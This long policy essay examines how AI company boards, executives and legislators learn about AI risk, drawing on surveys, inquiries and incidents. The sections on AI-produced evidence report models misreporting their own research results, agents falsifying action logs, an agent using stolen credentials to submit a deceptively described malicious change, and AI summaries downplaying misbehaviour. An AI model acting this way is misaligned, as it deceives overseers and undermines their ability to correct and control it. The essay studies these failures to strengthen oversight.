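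Two sound studies can also leave leaders with opposite impressions. A month before METR's report, Owen and Bye (2026) concluded in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI was "far from automating AI R&D". They work at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and had tested whether a model could complete a research project by itself. METR instead estimated how much AI speeds up a company full of researchers who use it. Both findings can be true, but a chief executive who heard only one would plan the year very differently from one who heard only the other.

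### Forecasts

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and a large sample of Americans when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled expert. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be able to make such a discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*).

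*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026) summarizes the study in Korean and describes its methods. The 1,334 employees came from every department, so they were not all technical staff. The 10,980 adults had signed up to take online surveys, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the US population. Adults could answer "don't know", and the results for each question leave out the 12% to 21% who did. Employees did not have that option but could skip a question. When the pollsters repeated the survey in September, the share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose to 44%.

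These details don't come close to explaining a gap of 52 percentage points, but its size doesn't show who is right. The survey also didn't compare employees with their leaders, who may be even more confident. In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, predicted that AI would work with people to make a Nobel-winning discovery within 12 months, according to AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*. Anthropic's staff probably have little to teach their chief executive about how fast AI might progress. The gap matters more when the staff or their chief executive brief a minister who thinks like most of the public.

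A better test is to compare AI experts with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments but usually aren't AI specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in 2022. They made forecasts over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to give persuasive reasons, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, while AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

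The experts gave the correct outcome nearly four times the probability the superforecasters did, but anyone who had answered 50% would have beaten both groups. This is also a single question, and events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a newer panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Its experts included policy researchers and economists as well as AI scientists. The table gives some results from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The first two rows concern METR's tests of the longest software tasks a model can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a human expert would need.

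| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will a model manage tasks of eight hours or more? (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| What is the longest task a model will manage by the end of 2026? (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Will AI's effect on the US over 20 years be positive? (share answering yes) | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. All three groups had therefore expected it to take about eight months to reach roughly the level that was reached within weeks. The specialists predicted this no better than the superforecasters did. Still, these errors suggest that leaders should take staff seriously when staff expect faster progress than outsiders do.

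The panel also predicted when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. That difference is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since they gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

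Weak evidence suggests that experts notice change earlier. The institute twice asked the same people to predict how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale up to 10. In 2025, the experts' average was 7.86 and the superforecasters' was 7.50. Nine months later, the superforecasters' average had risen to 7.89, close to the experts' earlier average. The superforecasters may have been catching up with people who understood the subject better, or both groups may have been reacting to the same news, since the experts' average rose too.

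None of these comparisons singles out people who test unreleased models. A company could check these testers' forecasts fairly easily by asking them to write down a probability before each evaluation and scoring it against the result. After fifty or so predictions, the chief executive would have a reasonable idea of whose forecasts to trust and whether any were more accurate than extending the recent trend.

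### Why staff may overrate or underrate risk

Selection alone could produce the gap in the survey, even if working at Anthropic taught employees nothing about the future. People who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have to be about 16 times as likely to work there as people who don't, because the odds of expecting one are 39 to 61 among the public and 91 to 9 among employees. That ratio is large, but the company recruits heavily from people who were already deeply interested in AI. Asking new employees the same questions before they start and again a year later would help to separate what they learned from what they already believed.

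Who joins and who leaves can skew staff opinions about danger in either direction. People who think AI is harmless have little reason to join a safety team, while people who think nobody should build it are likely to stay away or resign, as Jacob Coxon did. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tensions at Anthropic, which now employs both effective altruists and people hoping to benefit from its stock-market listing. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many worry about AI causing a catastrophe. The average opinion at such a company depends partly on whom it has hired recently.

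Shares give staff a financial reason to believe that a model is safe enough to release. A disaster might make the shares worthless, which is a reason for caution, but an employee can lose no more than the shares are worth, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. Money can also encourage people to exaggerate danger. A warning that a model is frighteningly capable also advertises it, and a safety team may get a bigger budget if executives are worried. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported one specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were "pure hype".

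Technical staff's knowledge of AI is hard to separate from their enthusiasm for it. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, while only 5% of American workers expected this of theirs. Staff have some evidence for their views because they have watched AI do their own work. But much of that work is writing code, and someone who has seen AI transform programming may assume too quickly that it will do the same for laboratory experiments.

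AI specialists also tend to be more hopeful than the public about AI's future. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, told the podcaster Wiblin that the difference in surveys was "night and day". The optimists may be right about the benefits, since they know the technology better, but they may also have got used to its faults.

Even an unbiased specialist knows only part of what determines a risk. Someone who can judge whether a browser attack works may not know how quickly hospitals update their browsers. A virologist may know that a model's instructions are correct but not whether a terrorist group could follow them. The overall risk estimate that reaches the board combines several such judgements, and whoever combined them may not be an expert in any of the subjects.

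### When an AI system produces the evidence

The people at the bottom of the hierarchy increasingly rely on summaries themselves, because AI agents do so much of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. A director who asks to speak to the person who saw the evidence may find that nobody did, because information can now be filtered before any human reads it.

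Owen and Bye found that AI models' reports on their own work could be seriously misleading. They gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better method for the later stages of training an AI model. They compared the results with a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% after the researchers excluded gains made outside the rules and adjusted for the method making training much slower. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

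Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a new method scores the same as the old one on average, but its score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will come out about 1.5 points ahead on average. The models' transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs in passing, for only some of its measurements, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them.

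Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did very little or borrowed from earlier work. Most of what the models wrote wasn't directly untrue, so a reader who checked each sentence could still have been misled. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had been cheating or were confused. They used only one task, and newer models scored better on it, probably because the paper was in their training data. But one of those models, GPT-6 Astra, didn't mention that its method came from the paper.

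AI-written work can still be useful. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on their organisation's ordinary tasks, such as planning research projects, and the best two scored 65% on average. A leader could reasonably treat a report of that quality as a draft that needs work from someone who knows the subject.

Another problem for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack was that some of the records were false. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, an agent had falsified the log of its actions. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious experiments, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to find, and they knew that their search had missed some cases.

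The investigators had six days, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, even though copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages. At one point it left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. It also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

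Some of its summaries made the agents' behaviour look better than it was. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI agent review the incident, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

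They disclosed all of this themselves, and they could not have got through so much material in the time without AI help. The errors in the two studies could mislead a leader in different ways. The Epoch models made their abilities look greater than they were, while the Hugging Face summaries could make an agent's misbehaviour look less serious than it was.

A leader who receives a report based on AI-written evidence should ask:

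- Which of the main conclusions did a person trace back to the original records? Nobody can read all the records, but someone can check the five or ten claims on which the decision depends.
- Could the AI system under test have changed the records, and is there a copy that it couldn't reach?
- How many times did the model try, and what happened in the attempts that the report leaves out?
- Did a different model repeat the analysis? One from another developer would be less likely to share the first model's blind spots, although the company might have to show its secrets to a competitor's system.
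- Would the analysis have found the problem if it had been there?

A practical way to answer the last question is to hide a few falsified transcripts among the real ones before the analysis starts and see how many the AI analyst finds. If it found eight out of ten and also reported 96 real cases of falsification, the true number would probably be nearer 120. That estimate would still be too low if the agents were better at falsifying records than the people who planted the fakes.

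## How do ministers and legislators form their views of AI risk?

Ministers and legislators are further from the tests than any chief executive, and AI is one of dozens of subjects they must handle. They also hear from many people who want something from them.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. She works for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By her estimate, 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot now and then. One told her that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably risky, because "That is what boards are for!" Members of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems,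 and some members of the House of Lords had none.

These are a campaigner's impressions. Politicians who accept a briefing on AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't, so the average member may have known even less.

### Who tells them

| Channel | What it conveys well | Whose interests shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servants | What the government can legally and practically do | Their department's, which may include promoting the industry |
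| Political advisers | What the party and the voters will accept | The politician's, and their own careers |
| Company executives and lobbyists | Facts about unreleased models and incidents | The company's |
| Academics | How strong the evidence is and where specialists disagree | Their own field's, and those of whoever invited them |
| Live demonstrations | That a model can do a particular thing | Those of whoever chose the example |
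| The press | That something has happened, often within hours | Competition for readers, and sources' reasons for talking |
| Insiders who speak publicly | What staff believe and how the company behaves | Their own convictions, and sometimes a quarrel with an employer |

A British minister usually reads a short paper in which civil servants set out the options and recommend one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, is responsible for both AI safety and attracting AI investment, so the officials summarising a risk may work alongside colleagues seeking investment from the company that created it.

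Members of the US Congress rely more on their own staff, and a few bring in a specialist temporarily. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) describes advising Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024. She had previously spent 19 years at a NASA laboratory, where she worked on machine learning for space exploration. A specialist like her can explain a technical report without wanting anything from the people who wrote it, but only a few of the 535 voting members have one.

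Companies get far more of ministers' time than their critics do. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts 530 AI-related meetings in British ministers' published records between late 2024 and the end of 2025. The lead department had 8.7 meetings with industry for every one with anybody else, and Google and its DeepMind unit alone had 37, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined. The post's writers disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that works with ControlAI, but the counts come from official disclosures, which leave out informal contact. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than in any previous quarter, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

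Some imbalance is unavoidable, because a minister who wants to know about an unreleased model has to ask its developer. But the opinions of fifty companies are not independent, and in Krishna and Morgan's model, a second adviser who is biased in the same direction as the first adds little.

Executives also choose when to share what they know. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Dario Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September 2026 but did not mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told US officials on October 8 and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. One official accused the company of "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews. The industry says the government's process for reporting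 incidents is unclear. The official's accusation and the company's explanation could both be true. It is reasonable to wait until the facts are solid, but the same unspoken rule keeps employees from warning their bosses early.

Academics have less commercial interest, but politicians still have to choose which ones to hear. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private one-hour briefing on September 16 with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, so senators could question someone who had read the agents' transcripts. But all three guests were known for taking catastrophic risks seriously, and the phrase "extraordinary dangers" appeared in the invitation.

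Other academics might have left a different impression. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% gave an answer about existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI, which shows that three very worried experts are not a cross-section of the field. The other 97% don't necessarily think the risk is negligible, since a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation.

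Demonstrations need the least explanation. AI Law Wiki describes a briefing where members of the US House of Representatives saw AI models with their safeguards bypassed. Representative Gabe Evans said afterwards that, when asked about things like making a nuclear bomb, the models "gave answers to all of those things". A member who watches this learns immediately that safeguards can fail. But almost nobody in the room could tell whether the answers were correct, or whether they went beyond what a library would provide. Seeing the models' behaviour first-hand can make it harder for members to notice what they don't understand about it.

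Press coverage matters partly because politicians take it as a sign of what voters care about. García Martínez brought recent articles to her meetings and found that parliamentarians often asked to keep them. She also advises campaigners to avoid technical detail, because a politician who can't repeat an argument won't defend it in public. This is sensible advice for campaigners, but it means that politicians don't hear about much of the uncertainty.

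By May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, which cites warnings of extinction and calls for binding regulation. ControlAI's briefings open with a list of famous people who have given such warnings, so a signature may reflect trust in those people more than a judgement about the evidence.

### What officials think

Good surveys of serving ministers and legislators are scarce. The closest recent one is the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, which surveyed 111 current and former American officials, military officers and experts between April and July 2026. Two in five thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. A third expected AI to be operating irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. Among those who gave both an estimate of the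 risk of catastrophe and a level of risk they considered acceptable, 61% gave an estimate at or above that level.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, and 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy or strategy. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a typical minister thinks. But the respondents are the kind of people who brief ministers, and many were worried. They worried more about people misusing AI than about AI escaping human control, and 72% put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to national security.

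Politicians can mean very different things by "AI risk". At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about AI systems refusing on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026).

### How officials respond to evidence

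Better information changes what some politicians do. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with Brazilian local governments (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). In the larger one, they invited the mayors of 881 randomly chosen municipalities to a 45-minute session about research on sending taxpayers reminder letters, and left 937 others as a comparison group. About 38% of the invited mayors came. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities were sending such letters 15 to 24 months later, and attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. Across all invited municipalities, the invitation therefore raised the share by about 4 points (0.38 × 10).

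The other experiment offered 764 officials, most of them mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, they would give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a result. They changed their estimates more when the study was larger, though about a quarter didn't change their estimates at all. On average, the officials showed no sign of favouring results that agreed with their existing beliefs.

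This is encouraging, but reminder letters are cheap and easy, and no powerful company opposes them. The mayors also heard about them from an association they trusted.

Officials do worse at judging how certain a finding is. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested 400 people, most recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff. Compared with the researchers, the policymakers expected development programmes to work better and were more confident in that expectation, although they knew less about the programmes.

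Vivalt and Coville compared people's answers with a standard rule for combining an old estimate with a new finding:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (finding − old estimate), where k = v²/(v² + s²).

Here v is the person's uncertainty about the old estimate and s is the uncertainty of the finding. Suppose an official thinks an AI model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by 2 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 1 point, and a new trial finds an increase of 6 points. If the trial's uncertainty is also 1 point, k is 0.5 and the official should revise the estimate to 4 points. If the trial's uncertainty is 3 points, k is 0.1 and the revised estimate should be only 2.4 points.

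People in the experiment paid too little attention to this difference. Their ranges of belief were 31% narrower than the rule would have given them, and they gave more weight to good news than to bad, which the Brazilian experiment had not found. Researchers and policymakers had much the same biases. Telling people the sample size worked better than giving them a margin of error, so it may help if a briefing on an AI test states how many people or runs the test involved.

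Vivalt and Coville's participants were mostly specialists and middle-ranking officials. Vivalt and Coville point out that more senior policymakers often rely on briefings from people like these. A minister may therefore adopt an adviser's overconfidence without seeing the study behind the advice.

Politics makes the problem much worse. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, surveyed 954 Danish city councillors. In one experiment, councillors saw how many parents were satisfied with two fictitious schools. The first had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and the second had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84% satisfied against 77%, but a hurried reader might pick the first because it had more satisfied parents.

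When the schools were called A and B, roughly three quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. In other versions one school was public and the other private, and the researchers ran a similar experiment about road maintenance. Councillors whose ideology matched the right answer then got it right 84% to 98% of the time, compared with 38% to 61% for those whose ideology most conflicted with it. Ordinary Danes showed a broadly similar bias.

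Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to help. In a third experiment, they gave some councillors one row of figures and others three or five, all pointing the same way. When the private provider did better, extra rows increased the effect of ideology. The published regression implies that councillors who most favoured private provision improved from about 77% correct with one row to 92% with five, while those who most favoured public provision fell from about 50% to 42%. The gap widened mostly because councillors who already agreed with the evidence read it more accurately. When the public provider did better, extra rows made no clear difference.

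Making people justify their answers is a common suggestion for reducing such bias. In a later experiment, *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, this helped members of the Danish public, but politicians resisted it. Christensen and Moynihan found some evidence that the job itself makes politicians resistant, since the members of the public most interested in politics responded best.

The Brazilian and Danish results are easier to reconcile if the effect of evidence depends on how partisan the subject is. Few people support or oppose reminder letters out of party loyalty, but the left and right disagree about public and private schools. AI risk may be becoming a partisan issue in the United States. If it becomes one, the same briefing will inform one party more than the other.

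### BSE and Covid-19

Two British public inquiries had something the experiments lack, which is access to the papers that ministers actually received.

Government vets identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in November 1986. Their laboratory limited what it told outsiders in the first half of 1987, partly for fear of harming exports, and ministers learned of the disease only that June. In 1988 the government asked a small group under the zoologist Richard Southwood to assess the danger. In February 1989 the group reported that a risk to human health was most unlikely, but added that, if this was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

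The BSE inquiry, which reported in 2000, found that officials and ministers cited the Southwood report for years as though it had settled the matter. They repeated its conclusion without the warning attached to it, much as March and Simon would have predicted. The inquiry decided that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent a panic, so they reassured the public, which encouraged people to be careless about the existing precautions. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

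The advisers had also left out an option before their advice reached ministers. Southwood later said his group had thought a ban on cattle brains and similar offal in all human food was a "no-goer" with the ministry. This resembles the pandering that Che, Dessein and Kartik described, in which advisers recommend what they think the decision-maker will accept. Ministers introduced a ban of that kind later in 1989, so the advisers had underestimated what ministers would accept.

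Southwood's estimate looked better then than it does now, because sheep had suffered from a related disease for more than two centuries without any known harm to people. Officials' avoidable mistake was to treat a provisional judgement as permanent.

The Covid-19 inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that ministers had seen too narrow a range of scientific opinion before the pandemic and had not challenged the advice they got. Britain had prepared mainly for influenza. The inquiry blamed "groupthink" among advisers who had too little freedom to disagree.

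The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, covered decisions during the pandemic. One argument for delaying restrictions had been that the public would soon tire of them, an idea known as "behavioural fatigue". The inquiry found that this idea had no basis in behavioural science. Ministers could easily have taken it for expert advice. The inquiry also cited an estimate from modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

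Some of the advice was wrong before it reached ministers, so even a minister with perfect access to it would have been badly misinformed. On March 16, 2020, the government's scientific advisory group said that cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later, it put the doubling time for intensive-care patients at three to four days. Over two weeks, the number of patients would grow about sixfold with a doubling time of 5.5 days, and 16-fold with one of 3.5 days.

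Others struggled to understand exponential growth at all. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, found some scientific concepts hard and needed repeated explanations. Vallance also said that when an adviser from another European country mentioned a leader who had trouble with exponential curves, everyone on the call laughed because they recognised the problem. Understanding AI capabilities that double every few months requires the same kind of reasoning.

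### September 2026

When Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, members of Congress reacted within hours. By that Friday, dozens, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a pause in development, a special session and a select committee on AI. The response was broader than after earlier warnings from staff and included lawmakers who rarely joined debates on AI (BNN Bloomberg, *'AI could kill all humans'*, 2026).

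Legislation moved much less. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centres. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's post with uniting three senators behind one bill. But Senator John Thune, who helped write the bill, had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

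The members had also had plenty of warning. Stanciuc reported that 51 House Democrats had signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic in August about agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI and outside investigators had published long accounts of the Hugging Face incident two weeks before Coxon resigned. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributes much of Congress's interest to those attacks. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023.

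Members learned from Coxon's post that staff at the leading companies sincerely believed their work might soon kill everyone. The post contained little about any model. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. No official channel would have conveyed these beliefs, because safety frameworks and system cards report test results and have no place for what the testers fear. Members also learned that their voters had heard the warning, which probably influenced members more than the estimate did.

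The resignation alone was weak evidence of danger. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 technical staff, and one in a thousand would resign each year with a dramatic public warning even if the risk were small. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, so a member of Congress should have expected one whether the danger was large or small. Agreement from senior people who had stayed was stronger evidence, because they were less likely to say such things without believing them.

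Supporters of regulation saw a warning that Congress needed. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) argued that legislation had become hard to put off when researchers and two chief executives were asking for a slower pace. Carson runs an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and wants compulsory incident reporting, guaranteed access for auditors and binding standards for risky internal tests. None of these depends on whether Coxon's forecast is right. Compulsory reporting would also have covered the effects of Anthropic's models on government websites, which neither Coxon nor Amodei told Washington about in September.

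Other politicians saw the warnings mainly as alarmism. Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a select committee because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to study AI in depth.

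Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei on October 5 to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". He asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction, according to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026). The question is fair, but a company that believed in this risk and hid it from investors would be behaving worse. Moreno's critics could also point out that bosses who dislike bad news tend to hear less of it. By late October, even officials who favoured AI were telling Curi that they wished its founders would keep quiet.

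The complaint about missing evidence is largely correct about Coxon's post, but it is a weaker argument against acting, because Congress had done little with the detailed evidence it received in August.

A third group suspected the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which rules end up serving the industry they are meant to control, for example because only large companies can afford to comply. The suspicion is reasonable, given industry's access to ministers and the AI safety bill that Anthropic put forward in the autumn. That bill would have overridden state laws and counted an incident as catastrophic only if it caused at least 50 deaths. But California's law uses a similar threshold, and Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replace them.

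A legislator can test for capture, without judging anyone's sincerity, by working out what each proposed rule would cost the company proposing it. Compulsory outside testing might burden a smaller rival more than Anthropic, while a delay that applied only to the most advanced models would cost Anthropic more than its rival. Coxon doesn't fit the capture theory well, because he gave up his shares in the company and suggested pausing the work that makes them valuable.

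## How can a board check what it is told?

Directors have powers that ministers and members of Congress mostly lack. They can dismiss the chief executive, hire their own experts and order managers to produce records. But outside directors work part-time, and managers choose most of what these directors read.

A board can get better access to information and help in understanding it, but it also has to consider the incentives of the people who inform it, especially who pays them and who can fire them.

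### Internal audit

Most listed companies divide risk management in a similar way, according to Schuett. The people who make a product are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. A chief risk officer tells directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that assessment.

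Auditors at an AI company could examine how staff decide which capabilities to test for, sit in on discussions of the results, and question interpretations that seem too convenient. Schuett also wants them to check whether staff follow the safety framework in earnest. Pausing development is extremely costly, so the people who judge whether the safeguards are adequate have a strong reason to say they are.

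Auditors could also directly measure how much is filtered out on the way up, by picking serious findings from the testers' records and checking whether each one reached the board. The sample needn't be large. If one finding in five doesn't reach the board, tracing ten would find at least one that didn't about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

Gomez and colleagues compare audits of a model, of the technical systems around it, and of the company's governance. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and its findings go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last longer, but they can miss what staff actually do. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, yet staff left a known software flaw unpatched and attackers used it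 to break in.

The Hugging Face incident suggests that independent checks are more lacking for a company's systems and governance than for its models. METR was already testing OpenAI's models, but there is no sign that anyone independent had checked what staff would do if they saw agents passing notes. An auditor could have described that situation to a few researchers and asked whom they would tell.

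This check would not have required access to the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. An auditor can confirm from board minutes and written procedures that a sensible rule exists, but needs interviews and incident records to find out whether anyone follows it. Weights and raw logs matter more for checking the model itself, and they are the most dangerous things to share.

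A company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees can examine sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may also be selling consultancy services to the company. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its whole audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

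A harder problem is that audits are slow compared with model releases. Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, so three models could come out between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and OpenAI released Astra only four weeks after reaching its worrying conclusion about the model. Auditors are therefore better placed to test the reporting system in advance than to check the report on a particular model.

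Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and lower perceived risk. Lower perceived risk is weak evidence that audits work, because an ineffective audit would also lower it if people found the audit reassuring. Schuett also acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

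### A chief risk officer

A chief risk officer takes part in decisions, so the board can hear an objection before a release instead of reading about it in the next audit. Reporting directly to the board protects an officer who objects. The officer can meet directors without the chief executive present, and ideally only the board can dismiss the officer or cut their pay. This arrangement slows launches and probably causes some friction between the officer and the chief executive.

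The best evidence comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored about 70 large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its five best-paid executives and earned a salary closer to the chief executive's. The score also reflected how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

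Banks with higher scores before the 2007–08 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Their shares also fell less on the worst 5% of trading days (about 12 or 13 days a year). Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with a lower risk of such extreme losses in the next.

Cautious directors at these banks might have both appointed a powerful risk officer and avoided subprime mortgages, so the officer would get credit for the directors' caution. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this, partly by comparing banks with themselves over time, but a change in the board's attitude could still affect both the officer's standing and the bank's lending.

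The score also reflects the officer's status more than whom the officer reports to. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and profitability in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Again, the reporting line may not have caused the difference, and both studies rely heavily on evidence from one crisis.

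The bank results are an uncertain guide for AI companies. Bank risk officers have decades of data on loans that went bad, while an AI risk officer may have to judge a kind of harm that has never happened. Ellul and Yerramilli also measured losses to the bank and its shareholders, which directors already have good reason to avoid, whereas much of the damage from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people. The bank studies are a decent argument for giving a risk officer seniority and access to the board, but they don't show how much danger this would prevent at an AI company.

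### Directors who understand the science

Two directors on OpenAI's board, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, need little help understanding a technical report. Kolter chairs the board's safety committee. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. On September 9, 2026, he joined the board of its non-profit foundation, which controls the company that builds the models.

Evidence from accounting suggests that directors' expertise can matter more than their independence. In *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2005), Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha compared 159 American companies that had to correct their published earnings with 159 similar companies that did not. Having more independent directors made no clear difference, but companies with an independent director who knew accounting or finance were significantly less likely to need a correction.

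Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–08 crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and thought them worth taking. A director who knows AI could likewise understand a test report and still be too enthusiastic about the model, so a board needs to know a candidate's views on risk as well as their qualifications.

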